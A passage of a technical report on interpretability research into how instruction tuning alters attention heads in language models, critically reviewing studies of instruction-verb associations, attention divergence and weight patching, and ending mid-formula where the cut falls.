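# How instruction tuning changes what attention heads attend to

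## How a head chooses what to read, and what tuning could change

Instruction tuning trains a language model that can already continue text to carry out requests. Developers first pretrain the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. They then train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, and often add preference training, which favors the responses people rate more highly. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) calls the model a base model before this further training and an instruct model after it. The two have the same architecture, with weight matrices of the same dimensions, and differ only in the numbers inside those matrices. This makes them unusually easy to compare, because a researcher can give both the same sentence and look at the same component in each.

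Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared the model LLaMA with Vicuna, its instruction-tuned descendant, and found that tuning strengthened the heads' associations with verbs that state a task. This could be rewiring, in which different heads handle the task or old heads take on a new job. It could also be reweighting, which some authors call gating, in which the pretrained heads do what they did before, only more strongly or on a different mix of words. The two are hard to tell apart because of how a head works.

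### The parts of the model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds something to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes into it stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

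In each layer, attention heads gather information from the current token and earlier ones and add the result to the current token's stream. Feed-forward neurons then process each token position separately. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

Instruct models also come with a chat template, which uses special tokens to separate the messages of a conversation and label each with its role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model doesn't need a template, because it simply continues the text the user supplies. So in ordinary use, the base and instruct versions of a model receive different input even when the user types the same words.

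### Where a head reads and what it writes

Take one head at one token position *i*, where the residual stream holds the vector $x_i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each token up to and including *i* by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score of token *j* measures how well its key matches the query:

$$s_j = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

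where *d* is the length of the query vector. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The head then uses these weights to mix information from the tokens, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_j\, W_V x_j$$

The query-key weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, appear only in the score and determine where the head reads. The value-output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head writes once it has read a token. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are completely separable. They suggest a thought experiment in which you run the model once, record every head's attention weights, and then run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the query-key weights have no further influence, so whatever the heads still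 do comes from the value-output weights.

As a small example, consider a head reading the prompt "Translate the cat", which follows a special marker that opens every text. At the position of "cat", the head gives the marker a score of 3, "Translate" 1, "the" 0 and "cat" itself 1. "Translate" then gets $e^1/(e^3+e^1+e^0+e^1)$ of the head's attention, or 2.72 divided by 26.5, which is about 10%. If its score rose to 2.5 and the others stayed the same, its share would rise to about 34%.

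| Token | Score before | Attention before | Score after | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 3 | 76% | 3 | 56% |
| "Translate" | 1 | 10% | 2.5 | 34% |
| "the" | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3% |
| "cat" | 1 | 10% | 1 | 8% |

The first token's large share of the attention is typical, even though the token carries no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In the base version of LLaMA3-8B, the first token exceeded this threshold in 99% of heads. Tuning hardly changed the figure for the three LLaMA models they tested, but it lowered the figure for Mistral-7B from 97% to 88%.

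They also found that the first token has an unusually small value vector, so a head that reads it writes very little. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) treats a head that attends to a sink as effectively switched off. The change in the table therefore alters the mix of tokens and also makes the head more active, because the share of attention that goes to tokens other than the sink rises from 24% to 44%.

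The shares depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four leaves every share unchanged. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) show that a change that raises all of a head's scores equally therefore receives no gradient, so each token can only train the head to score candidates differently relative to one another. The share of "Translate" can also rise to 34% while its own score stays at 1, if the score of the first token drops from 3 to about 0.5. The share of "cat" then rises to 34% as well, and a study that measured only the instruction's share would report a shift towards the instruction when only the first token's score had changed.

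### One rise, several possible causes

In the example where the score rises from 1 to 2.5, suppose the vector of "Translate" carries a feature, something like "verb of a request", at strength 1. No other token in the prompt has this feature. The head's query-key weights multiply the feature's strength by 1, giving a score of 1.

Tuning could raise that multiplier to 2.5, which would change the head itself. It could also leave the head unchanged and alter an earlier layer, so that "Translate" arrives with the feature at strength 2.5. Elhage and colleagues call this route composition. What earlier heads write into the residual stream becomes part of the keys and queries of later heads, and so changes where those heads read. The change can come through the query, if the vector at "cat" is different, or through the key, if the vector at "Translate" is different.

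The remaining possibility involves no change in any weight. When the same sentence is inside a chat template, the earlier heads have new tokens to read, and the vector of "Translate" may pick up the extra 1.5 from the markers around it. In all three cases attention rises from 10% to 34%, so the attention pattern alone can't show which of them happened.

Even small details of prompt format can do this on their own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model that always saw the opening marker at the start of its training texts loses its attention sink when a user leaves the marker out. If we remove the first token from the example above, "Translate" gets 42% of the attention, more than it got when its score rose.

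This cause is at least easy to exclude. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave the base and instruct versions of three models exactly the same tokens, with no template or system prompt, so any difference they measured had to come from the weights. *As a Language Model* (2026) runs base and instruct models both with and without the template to estimate the separate effects of tuning and the template. Developers tune instruct models to work with a template, so in the simpler design their heads may behave differently than they do in normal use.

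With the format held constant, the head's own weights and the vectors that reach it are still mixed together. One can write the score as $x^\top M y$, where $M$ combines the query-key weights, $x$ is the vector at the reading position and $y$ the vector at the token it scores. With primes for the instruct model, the difference splits exactly into two terms:

$$s' - s = x'^\top (M' - M)\, y' \;+\; \left(x'^\top M y' - x^\top M y\right)$$

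The first term is the effect of changed weights, and the second is the effect of changed inputs. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar split to find out why certain heads respond when researchers inject a concept into a model. It studies a single model with constant weights, so its split separates changes in the keys from changes in the query.

Even an exact split requires choosing which model's inputs to use when measuring the change in the head, and either choice is valid. Suppose tuning raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.5 and the strength of the feature from 1 to 1.67, so that their product rises from 1 to 2.5. Measured on the instruct model's inputs, as in the formula, the change in the head accounts for 0.83 of the 1.5 rise, which is more than half. Measured on the base model's inputs, it accounts for 0.5, or a third.

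Instruction tuning changes nearly all of a model's weight tensors, so altered query-key weights are little evidence that a head caused a change in the model's behavior. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the weight tensors of base and instruct models and found only 2 of 339 identical in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. The changes are small, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the blocks of the two versions in all eight configurations the study tested.

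The direction of the changes is more informative than their presence. Ruscio and Thompson compared 14 pairs of base and aligned models and found that updates to the query and key matrices were concentrated in the directions along which the heads' inputs vary most, at about twice the level expected by chance. The output matrices changed too, but those updates showed little concentration in the directions that most affect the model's predictions. The same pattern appeared late in the pretraining of a small model, before any alignment, so it seems to be a general feature of late training and doesn't show that heads learned to favor instructions.

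He and Cao report that, in the models they studied, tuning multiplied the main singular values of the weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) by nearly the same number and rotated the associated directions together. If scaling were the only change, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both shrank by the same factor, every score would shrink by the square of that factor and attention would spread out. Halving all the scores in the example, which is an exaggerated case, raises the attention on "Translate" from 10% to 19% but keeps the four tokens in the same order of preference.

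### Interventions

Researchers have to change parts of the model to find the cause. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run or model into another to see what behavior transfers with it. Weight patching copies a component's parameters from the instruct model into the base model and measures how much of the tuned behavior appears. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, to see what depends on it.

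These tests measure different things. If the rise to 34% came entirely from an earlier layer, copying the head's output from the instruct model into the base model would still bring over some of the tuned behavior, so the head would look important. Copying the head's weights would change nothing, because they didn't cause the rise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Weight Patching* because a component can look critical when it is collecting or amplifying signals from upstream. Their results place likely sources of instruction following in shallow layers, below the heads that gather the signal.

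In weight patching, Sun and colleagues swap only a head's query and output matrices, because many current models share key and value matrices among several heads. Since the swap changes both matrices at once, a positive result shows that something in the head matters, but not whether the head reads differently or writes differently. The test also cannot detect a change in the shared key matrix.

Testing one component at a time can also be misleading. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, copied a model's internal representation of an instruction into a run that lacked the instruction. Copying it at two layers together often helped far more than copying it at the two layers separately. If components depend on each other like this, a single patch or ablation can make a component look unimportant only because the test didn't also change the component it works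 with.

### Four questions that define the verdict

The words "rewiring" and "reweighting" become testable once they are broken into smaller questions about the heads behind a given behavior:

1. Do the same heads matter before and after tuning?
2. Do they write the same thing when they read the same token?
3. Do they select tokens by the same rule?
4. Do they connect to the same components?

If the answer to all four questions is yes and only the strengths differ, tuning has reweighted the model by any definition. If different heads matter, the heads write something new, or they connect to different components, tuning has rewired the model.

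Researchers usually begin with which heads matter, because this is the easiest thing to check. They rank all heads by their effect on a behavior in each model and compare the top of the lists. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) did this for the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Of the ten most important late heads, which retrieve the answer, nine were the same in the base and the instruct model, and their average effect was practically identical (0.117 and 0.118). Of the ten most important early heads, which carry the user's opinion, seven were the same. But the instruct model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). This is about as clear evidence of reweighting as the method can give. Training can also make other heads important. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) maps heads that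 become important only after a model is trained for reasoning, though that training differs from instruction tuning.

A head's value-output weights determine what it writes from the tokens it attends to. To test whether tuning changed this, one can hold the attention weights fixed, as in the thought experiment above, give both versions of the head the same input vectors, and compare the outputs. The inputs must match because a head with unchanged weights will pass on different information if a token's vector has changed before the head reads it. The query-key weights determine how the head selects tokens, so one can test the selection rule by giving both versions the same vectors and checking whether they rank the tokens alike.

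Connections are the least intuitive of the four because heads are linked only indirectly, through the residual stream. A later head connects to an earlier one when it reads the directions of the residual stream that the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of this link as the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later one's input weights. A connection can therefore change even if both heads remain important.

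*Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* formalizes the distinction by proving that a standard transformer with fixed weights can turn whole heads on or off at any given token but cannot redirect a head's output from one reader to another. Tuning can do this rewiring because it changes the weights. The paper also shows that a model can imitate rewiring by switching between spare heads. With two readers that must each pick one of 16 sources, about four heads per reader are enough. A connection that looks new after tuning could therefore be an old one that was switched off in the base model.

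### The borderline case

A head that reads new tokens after tuning may have changed how it selects them, even if it still writes as before. This is true of the head in the example if its query-key weights changed and its value-output weights did not. If a head's job is defined by what it writes, this change is reweighting, because the same operation now applies to a different mix of tokens. If the selection rule is also part of the job, the head has learned to do something new. This report uses the first definition, so it counts a change in the mix of tokens as reweighting when the head still writes as before.

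If the cause lies in an earlier layer, the disagreement about this head is resolved, because the head still selects by its old rule and only its input vectors have changed. The same question then applies to the earlier layer.

Published definitions differ on where gating ends and rewiring begins. Pandere and colleagues classify a change by the overlap between the two lists of important heads. They divide the number of heads on both lists by the number on either list, and before running the analysis they set a value above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low. For two lists of ten, high overlap means at least eight heads in common, and low overlap means at most four. If the overlap is high, they classify the result as gating even when connections have changed, and treat it as a subtype with rewired edges. The broader definition, which counts new connections as rewiring, would classify the same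 result as rewiring. The early heads in the sycophancy study, with seven of ten in common, score 0.54 and would fall in the undecided range between the thresholds, even though they look like a clear case of tuning strengthening existing heads.

The findings of Bigoulaeva and colleagues are even harder to classify. They report that a base model already forms a compact representation of the instruction, and that tuning enables this representation to determine which pathway in the later layers handles the query. If those pathways existed in the base model and tuning only learned to switch between them, gating is a fair description. If tuning created the link from the representation to the pathways, that link is a new connection, which counts as rewiring under the fourth question even if every head involved dates from pretraining.

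## Instruction verbs in the weights of the heads

Wu and colleagues started this line of work by comparing LLaMA and Vicuna. They looked for how tuning changed the rule a head uses to select tokens, which they read from the query-key weights without running the models on any prompt. They posted a first version of the paper in September 2023 and published the final one at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. By then they had added a second pair, Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, to check that the result wasn't specific to LLaMA. All four models have about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

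### From weight matrices to word pairs

Queries and keys in these models have 128 numbers each, so the score for word *a* reading word *b* is a sum of 128 products, one for each dimension:

$$s_{ab} \propto \sum_{d=1}^{128} q_d(a)\,k_d(b)$$

Without a prompt, Wu and colleagues still needed a vector for each word, so they used the input embedding, which the model looks up for a token before the first layer.

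They took the dimensions one at a time, because computing the whole sum for every pair of words in the vocabulary and keeping the highest gave redundant lists. For each dimension, they listed the 100 words with the highest query number and the 100 with the highest key number. Any word on the query list can pair with any word on the key list, which gives up to 10,000 pairs per dimension. Many of these pairs are meaningless, because a single dimension often responds to several unrelated kinds of word.

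The researchers filtered out unrelated word pairs using GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from counts of which words occur near each other. They kept a pair only if the GloVe vectors of its two words were unusually similar. Each word had its own threshold, equal to its average similarity to 1,000 frequent words plus 1.96 standard deviations, and a pair had to exceed the higher of its two words' thresholds. If similarities follow a bell curve, about one word in 40 exceeds a given word's threshold. The researchers then described each head by the pairs that appeared most often across its dimensions.

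Suppose one dimension of a head has "French", "paragraph" and "goalkeeper" on its query list, and "translate", "summarize" and "Tuesday" on its key list. Filtering with GloVe would probably keep the pairs French–translate and paragraph–summarize and drop goalkeeper–Tuesday. If tuning then moves "rewrite" into the top 100 words on the key side, the head may gain a pair for that verb, paragraph–rewrite.

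The real lists are less tidy. In the last layer of Vicuna, one head has the pairs mysql–server and apache–kernel, while others are full of first names (philip–stanley, brian–jane) and function words from several European languages. Wu and colleagues concede that the pairs often make sense individually but don't give the head a clear theme. They single out one dimension near the top of the model that already paired computer words before tuning. Tuning added GPU–motherboard and tab–keyboard and removed dense–bright, which looks like an old association becoming sharper. But it also added mongo–staat, and they warn that the new relations may not be valid.

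Turnover is the share of pairs that appear in only one of the two lists, before or after tuning, out of all the pairs in either list. It exceeded 35% for heads in the last few layers and was lower in the early ones. This measure somewhat overstates the change. Two lists of 100 that share 79 pairs contain 121 different pairs, and 79 divided by 121 is 65%, so a turnover of 35% means that about 21 of every 100 pairs were replaced. Pairs near rank 100 can also swap places after a tiny change in the weights, and tuning changes nearly all the weights a little. Turnover alone is therefore weak evidence that heads learned anything about instructions.

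### Instruction verbs against common verbs

In the more informative test, Wu and colleagues compared 45 verbs that typically state a task, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with 3,000 common verbs as a control. For each verb, they took the heads in which the number of pairs for that verb had changed and computed the share in which it had risen. A share of 50% means that as many heads gained pairs as lost them, which is roughly what random reshuffling would produce.

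| Models | Layers | Share for instruction verbs | Share for common verbs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Vicuna | 1–8 | 66% | 50% | 0.005 |
| LLaMA to Vicuna | 25–32 | 43% | 49% | not significant |
| Mistral to Mistral-Instruct | 1–8 | 69% | 53% | 0.011 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of verb didn't differ. In the lowest layers of LLaMA, about twice as many heads gained pairs for an instruction verb as lost them. This advantage disappeared by the last layers. The study divides each model into four bands of eight layers, and the gap is significant only in the lowest band in either family. The paper's summary, that instruction verbs gained "especially in the bottom and middle layers", overstates the result for the middle layers. The pair lists as a whole changed most in the last layers, where instruction verbs had no advantage.

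Testing four bands in two families makes eight tests, so some results could be significant by chance. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, the LLaMA result is still significant but the Mistral result isn't. However, the effect appears in the same band and the same direction in both families, which is less likely to happen by chance. The larger statistical worry is that the verbs aren't independent observations. "Write" and "create" have similar vectors and go through the same heads, so 45 verbs carry less information than 45 independent measurements would. The share also seems to vary a lot from verb to verb. Another version of the paper, with 35 instruction verbs and narrower bands, reports an average share of 78% for layers 1–4, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

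The percentages leave out every head in which the count for a verb stayed the same, so it is hard to tell how big the effect is. The lowest band of LLaMA has 256 heads. If the count for "translate" rose in 20 of them and fell in 10, the share of gains would be 67%. The share would be the same if the count rose in 160 heads and fell in 80, but the net gain would be eight times as large. The percentages also leave out the size of each gain, so a head that gains one pair counts as much as a head that gains twenty.

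The 3,000 common verbs are also an imperfect control, because most of them presumably occur far less often in tuning prompts than verbs like "write" and "explain". Training therefore has more chances to change how the model handles the instruction verbs, and the heads might have gained pairs for any word that is frequent in the tuning data, whether or not it states a task. A fairer comparison would use words such as "following" or "sentence", which are common in requests but don't name a task.

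### Reading heads through word embeddings

The method assumes that a word's input embedding approximates the vector a head receives. This is nearly true in the first layer, but a head in layer 20 receives a residual stream to which 19 layers have added their output. In "Translate the contract", the vector at "contract" may by then carry the information that someone wants the text translated, which the embedding of "contract" lacks. Wu and colleagues define attention using each layer's input but switch to the embeddings when they interpret the heads.

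This objection undermines any conclusion about the deeper layers, but it affects the main result less, because the significant differences come from layers 1–8, where the substitution does the least harm. The method may be unable to detect a change in the deeper layers, so the low figure for layers 25–32 is not evidence that tuning left those heads unchanged.

Even in the first layer, a list can change when the head weights don't, because tuning can also alter the embeddings. Normalization adds a smaller distortion. The models rescale each vector before it enters a head, by an amount that depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues treated this step as part of the weight matrices, but a fixed matrix can't reproduce it, so words with long embeddings may rank higher than they should.

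Taking dimensions one at a time causes a different problem, because the head uses only the sum of their contributions. In a head with two dimensions, for example, the first might contribute 2 × 3 = 6 to the score for a pair of words and the second −3 × 2 = −6. The pair could enter the list because of the first dimension, although its total score is 0. The method also misses some pairs that the head scores highly, because the lists contain only the words with the highest values, and two strongly negative values also multiply to a positive one (−2 × −3 = 6).

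Single dimensions also have no fixed meaning. Rotating a head's queries and keys together, within limits set by how LLaMA and Mistral encode word positions, changes the top words in each dimension but leaves every attention score the same. Two heads that behave identically can therefore have different word lists, and tuning could in principle change a head's lists without changing what it attends to.

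McCormick (2025), in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, avoids this by multiplying the query and key matrices together first:

$$W^P = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Projecting a word's embedding through the combined query-key matrix gives a "pattern vector", which can be compared with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary to see which words the head attends to. The matrix keeps the whole sum over the head's dimensions, so rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change it. The approach still starts from input embeddings and so doesn't help with the deeper layers, but repeating the verb count with this matrix would be an easy way to check the result for layers 1–8.

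The GloVe filter may also remove the pairs that matter most, because it keeps words that people use in similar contexts. To follow the request "Translate the cat", a model may need some head to connect "cat" with "translate", and the filter would probably remove that pair. The verb table also doesn't separate pairs with the verb on the key side from pairs with the verb on the query side. A head would attend to the verb only if the verb is on the key side, since a verb on the query side is the position from which the head attends to other words.

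The word lists contain no attention weights, which depend on all the tokens in a prompt. A new pair means at most that a head has a stronger tendency to connect those two words. Measuring attention requires separate experiments that run the model on prompts.

The verb table supports only the claim that, in the lowest quarter of the layers of two 7-billion-parameter models, tuning shifted the heads' word associations towards instruction verbs more than towards common verbs. This concerns how heads select tokens. The method doesn't examine the value-output weights, so it can't show whether any head writes something new after tuning. Most pairs survived tuning, which is consistent with heads keeping their old associations, but for the reasons above this is a rough indication.

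### How far instruction words influence the response

Wu and colleagues also ran the models on prompts, to measure how much each prompt token influences each token of the response. In principle, one removes prompt token $x_n$ and sees how far the probability of response token $y_m$ drops:

$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_m \text{ without } x_n)$$

Here $Z_m$ is the prompt plus the response up to that point. Removing each token in turn is slow, so they estimated the drop from the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the token's embedding. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to common words than to rare, meaningful ones. Raw scores would reflect this, so they rescaled the scores to give the most influential prompt token for each response token a 10, rounded the others up to whole numbers, and set scores of 7 or below to zero.

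Each prompt token now has a row of scores $S_n$, one for each response token. They condensed the row into a single number, the importance density:

$$a_n = \frac{\lVert S_n\rVert_1}{\lVert S_n\rVert_4}$$

The top is the sum of the scores. The bottom is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, and large scores dominate it. A prompt token that scores 10 for a single response token gets a density of 1. One that scores 10 for 16 response tokens gets 160 divided by 20, which is 8. The density is therefore high for tokens that influence many parts of the response, as one would expect an instruction to do. (The paper claims that, of two tokens with the same total, the one with the higher peak gets the higher density. The formula as printed does the opposite: leaving the cutoff aside, a single 10 gives 1, and two 5s give about 1.7.)

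The 632 prompts came from three public test sets. The researchers marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and labeled each response as following it or not. They labeled leniently, counting a response as following the instruction if it contained some information that helped to answer the request, even if it was badly organized or factually wrong.

| Prompt set | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
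|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words had a higher density in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets, and a higher density in Vicuna's successful responses than in its failures. The difference between the models on LIMA is extremely unlikely to be chance, with a p-value around 10⁻¹⁴. The result on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, is borderline, with a p-value of 0.038 in one version of the paper and 0.080 in another. The individual scores overlap a good deal. On LIMA, the gap of 0.29 between the models is smaller than the standard deviation within either model, which is between 0.4 and 0.5.

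The main difficulty is that the researchers scored each model on its own responses. In one of their examples, both models begin by repeating an email whose tone they are supposed to analyze. Only Vicuna goes on to produce the analysis. An analysis of tone depends on the words that ask for one, so part of the gap between Vicuna and LLaMA may reflect the text each model wrote. Scoring both models on the same response would isolate the effect of tuning. Wu and colleagues did this in a visual example in the first version, using 13-billion-parameter models and a reference response, and the instruction stood out more in Vicuna. But that example covers a single prompt, and the averages in the table don't control for differences between the responses.

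The position of the instruction is a less serious worry. Instructions usually come at the start or end of a prompt, and both models give more weight to the ends than to the middle. This difference is larger in LLaMA, so position alone should give instructions more weight in LLaMA than in Vicuna.

Repetition can also inflate the density score. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should have priority, Vicuna restated the question in several forms without properly answering it. The instruction still got a high density because each restatement depended on the original words. LLaMA seems likely to repeat prompts more often than Vicuna does, because it is a base model. If so, this would inflate LLaMA's scores and make the true gap larger than the measured one.

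A gradient covers every route through the network, including the feed-forward layers, so the higher density in Vicuna may not come from the heads with new verb pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that heads directly influence how a model understands instructions, but they didn't switch off or swap any heads to test this.

They also looked at the feed-forward layers, where later work places much of the change. They extracted the 300 main directions of variation in each layer's weights, listed the words closest to each direction, and had ChatGPT name the concept and the tasks it might serve. In the Mistral pair, the share of concepts useful for coding rose from 29.7% to 31.9%, and for math from 4.8% to 5.3%, while writing and translation showed no significant change. The mix of linguistic levels, such as grammar and meaning, stayed about the same. They describe this as a rotation of pretrained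 knowledge towards users' tasks. The differences are small and depend on ChatGPT's judgment of what the words in each list have in common.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the verb count on newer models, and there seems to be no published critique of it from 2025 or 2026. Later papers mostly cite it. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which compares how base models, instruct models and people process repeated words, cites the study as suggesting "deep representational changes" and not just changes of format. The verb table doesn't support such a strong reading, because so much of it depends on the lowest layers and on word embeddings.

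*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It examined the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in five pairs of base and instruct models, including the same Mistral pair. Tuning did not consistently change how similar these circuits are across languages. This is compatible with a shift towards instruction verbs and suggests that such a shift can leave other functions largely intact.

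Heads can also be identified by their effect on the model's output. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) ranks heads in Llama models by how much each contributes to predicting the correct next token when the prompt states or demonstrates a task. The top heads for written instructions had much smaller effects than the top heads for worked examples, which suggests that inferring a task from an instruction is spread over many heads. If so, instruction tuning could plausibly produce a slight shift in many heads, like the one in the verb table. Causal rankings and word lists could still pick out different heads, so it would be useful to compare them on the same models.

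It is less clear that a model needs to learn anything about instruction verbs during tuning. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions with their words shuffled. The model scored 62.3% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 60.9% for a model tuned on intact instructions. But shuffling leaves the verb in the prompt, so a model that relied on verbs and ignored word order would handle shuffled instructions well. The benchmark is also a poor measure of instruction following, since the untuned base model scored 65.8%.

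*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that models start to follow instructions after training on responses without instructions, and also after training on a single narrow task. Such models never see "translate" or "summarize" paired with a suitable response. If the word-pair method showed the same gain for instruction verbs in a model trained only on responses, frequent verbs in the tuning prompts couldn't be the cause. If it showed no gain, that would suggest a model can learn to follow instructions without the shift that Wu and colleagues reported.

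## Where heads look when the models read a prompt

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured models' attention weights as they processed text. They compared LLaMA with two instruction-tuned descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 examples written by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users.

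### Average attention on plain sentences

The text came from five English science articles, which the models read one sentence at a time. The sentences were about ten words long and contained no request. For each layer, Gao and colleagues averaged the attention of all the heads, dropped the start token, and rescaled the rest so that each word's attention to the words of the sentence added up to 1. They then measured how far two models' attention differed:

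$$D(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[D_{KL}(A_i\,\|\,B_i)+D_{KL}(B_i\,\|\,A_i)\right]$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the attention of word *i* in the two models, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The paper calls the whole expression the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the printed formula is a symmetrized Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed 0.69 for any word. The printed formula has no upper limit, and it reacts strongly when a word's share gets close to zero. Suppose one model splits its attention evenly between two words:

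| Second model's split | Printed formula | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.13 | 0.19 |

If the code follows the printed formula, a few words that receive almost no attention could account for much of a result. This matters less for the paper's conclusions than it might, because Gao and colleagues interpret every value relative to a reference computed the same way.

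The reference is the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B, which share their training data and differ only in details such as the separators between messages. Of the four tuned models, only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than this. Tuning LLaMA into Alpaca therefore changed its average attention no more than a minor revision of the tuning process changed Vicuna's. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed average attention by more than the reference in all three families. The reference is rough because it comes from a single pair of models, but the result doesn't support the idea that tuning reorganizes attention in general.

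The averaging could hide a change in a small number of heads. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 heads. If one of them raises its attention to a word from 10% to 42% and the others stay the same, the average rises by one percentage point. If another head makes the opposite change, the average stays the same.

In another analysis in the same paper, Gao and colleagues kept the heads separate, using a weighted combination of all the heads in a layer to predict how often people's eyes jumped from one word to another in the same sentences. In the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca, the predictions for native English speakers were significantly worse than LLaMA's in 16 of the 40 layers and significantly better in 4. Tuning therefore altered attention in much of the network, but only slightly, with the best layer's score falling from 55.66% to 55.05% of the ceiling set by how well readers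 predict one another.

### Adding an instruction to the sentence

Gao and colleagues then put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" in front of each sentence and compared each model's attention with and without the request. LLaMA's attention changed by more than the reference, especially in the shallow layers, so even a base model attends differently to a sentence when a request precedes it. In the deeper layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but persisted or grew in Alpaca and Vicuna.

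Any prefix moves the sentence to later positions and adds text for the heads to attend to. To control for this, the researchers also tried a prefix of five random words, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion." With this prefix, the tuned models' attention didn't change significantly more than LLaMA's in most layers, so their extra sensitivity is not a reaction to just any added text.

The control doesn't show which property of the request matters. Unlike the random words, both requests are grammatical and refer to the text that follows as "this sentence". A prefix such as "My sister wrote this sentence in German:" would share these features without asking for anything. If it had the same effect in the deep layers, the tuned models would be responding to a coherent introduction rather than to a request specifically.

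Gao and colleagues recorded attention only among the words of the original sentence and rescaled it to add up to 1, so their measurement excludes attention to the instruction itself. Suppose that at the word "Mars", a model assigns 20% of its attention to "translate", 40% to "humans" and 40% to "live" before tuning, and 60%, 20% and 20% after. Attention to the instruction has tripled, but the rescaled shares of "humans" and "live" are 50% each in both cases, so the measured change is zero.

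The result shows that, after tuning, a request has more influence on how the deep layers relate the words of the sentence to one another. The cause could lie in earlier layers rather than in the deep heads. Since the request already has an effect in LLaMA, the finding fits the idea that tuning strengthens something the base model does, but layer averages can't show whether the same heads are responsible.

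### Attention to the instruction in selected heads

Alongside their weight patching experiments, Sun and colleagues measured attention to the instruction directly. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole response in capital letters or using no commas. For the ten most critical heads, they compared the average attention to the instruction with the attention to the rest of the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B, the main model in the paper, has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), so ten heads are about 1.5% of the total.

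The critical heads in the instruct model attended substantially more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model, and also more than randomly chosen heads in the instruct model. The comparison with random heads indicates that a preference for the instruction is concentrated in certain heads. This is compatible with the small changes in Gao and colleagues' averages, because a large shift in ten heads out of 672 would barely affect the mean. The detailed analysis of individual components relies mainly on the capital-letters task, so it is less clear how general the pattern is.

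Sun and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that these heads route information about the instruction to later parts of the model. As evidence about what tuning changed, however, it has a selection problem, because they chose the heads for their importance in the instruct model. Consider four heads and the share of attention each gives to the instruction:

| Head | Base model | Instruct model |
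|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 10% |

The heads' average attention to the instruction is 25% in both models, so there is no general shift towards it. If we select the head that attends most to the instruction in the instruct model, we get head A, whose attention to it rose by 30 points. If we select using the base model instead, we get head D, whose attention to it fell by 30 points.

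Sun and colleagues selected heads for their effect and not for their attention, which makes the problem less direct. But the scores they use to rank components also favor heads that changed. For activation patching, the score of a head is

$$E=\frac{F(\text{base with the instruct head's output})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{instruct})-F(\text{base})}$$
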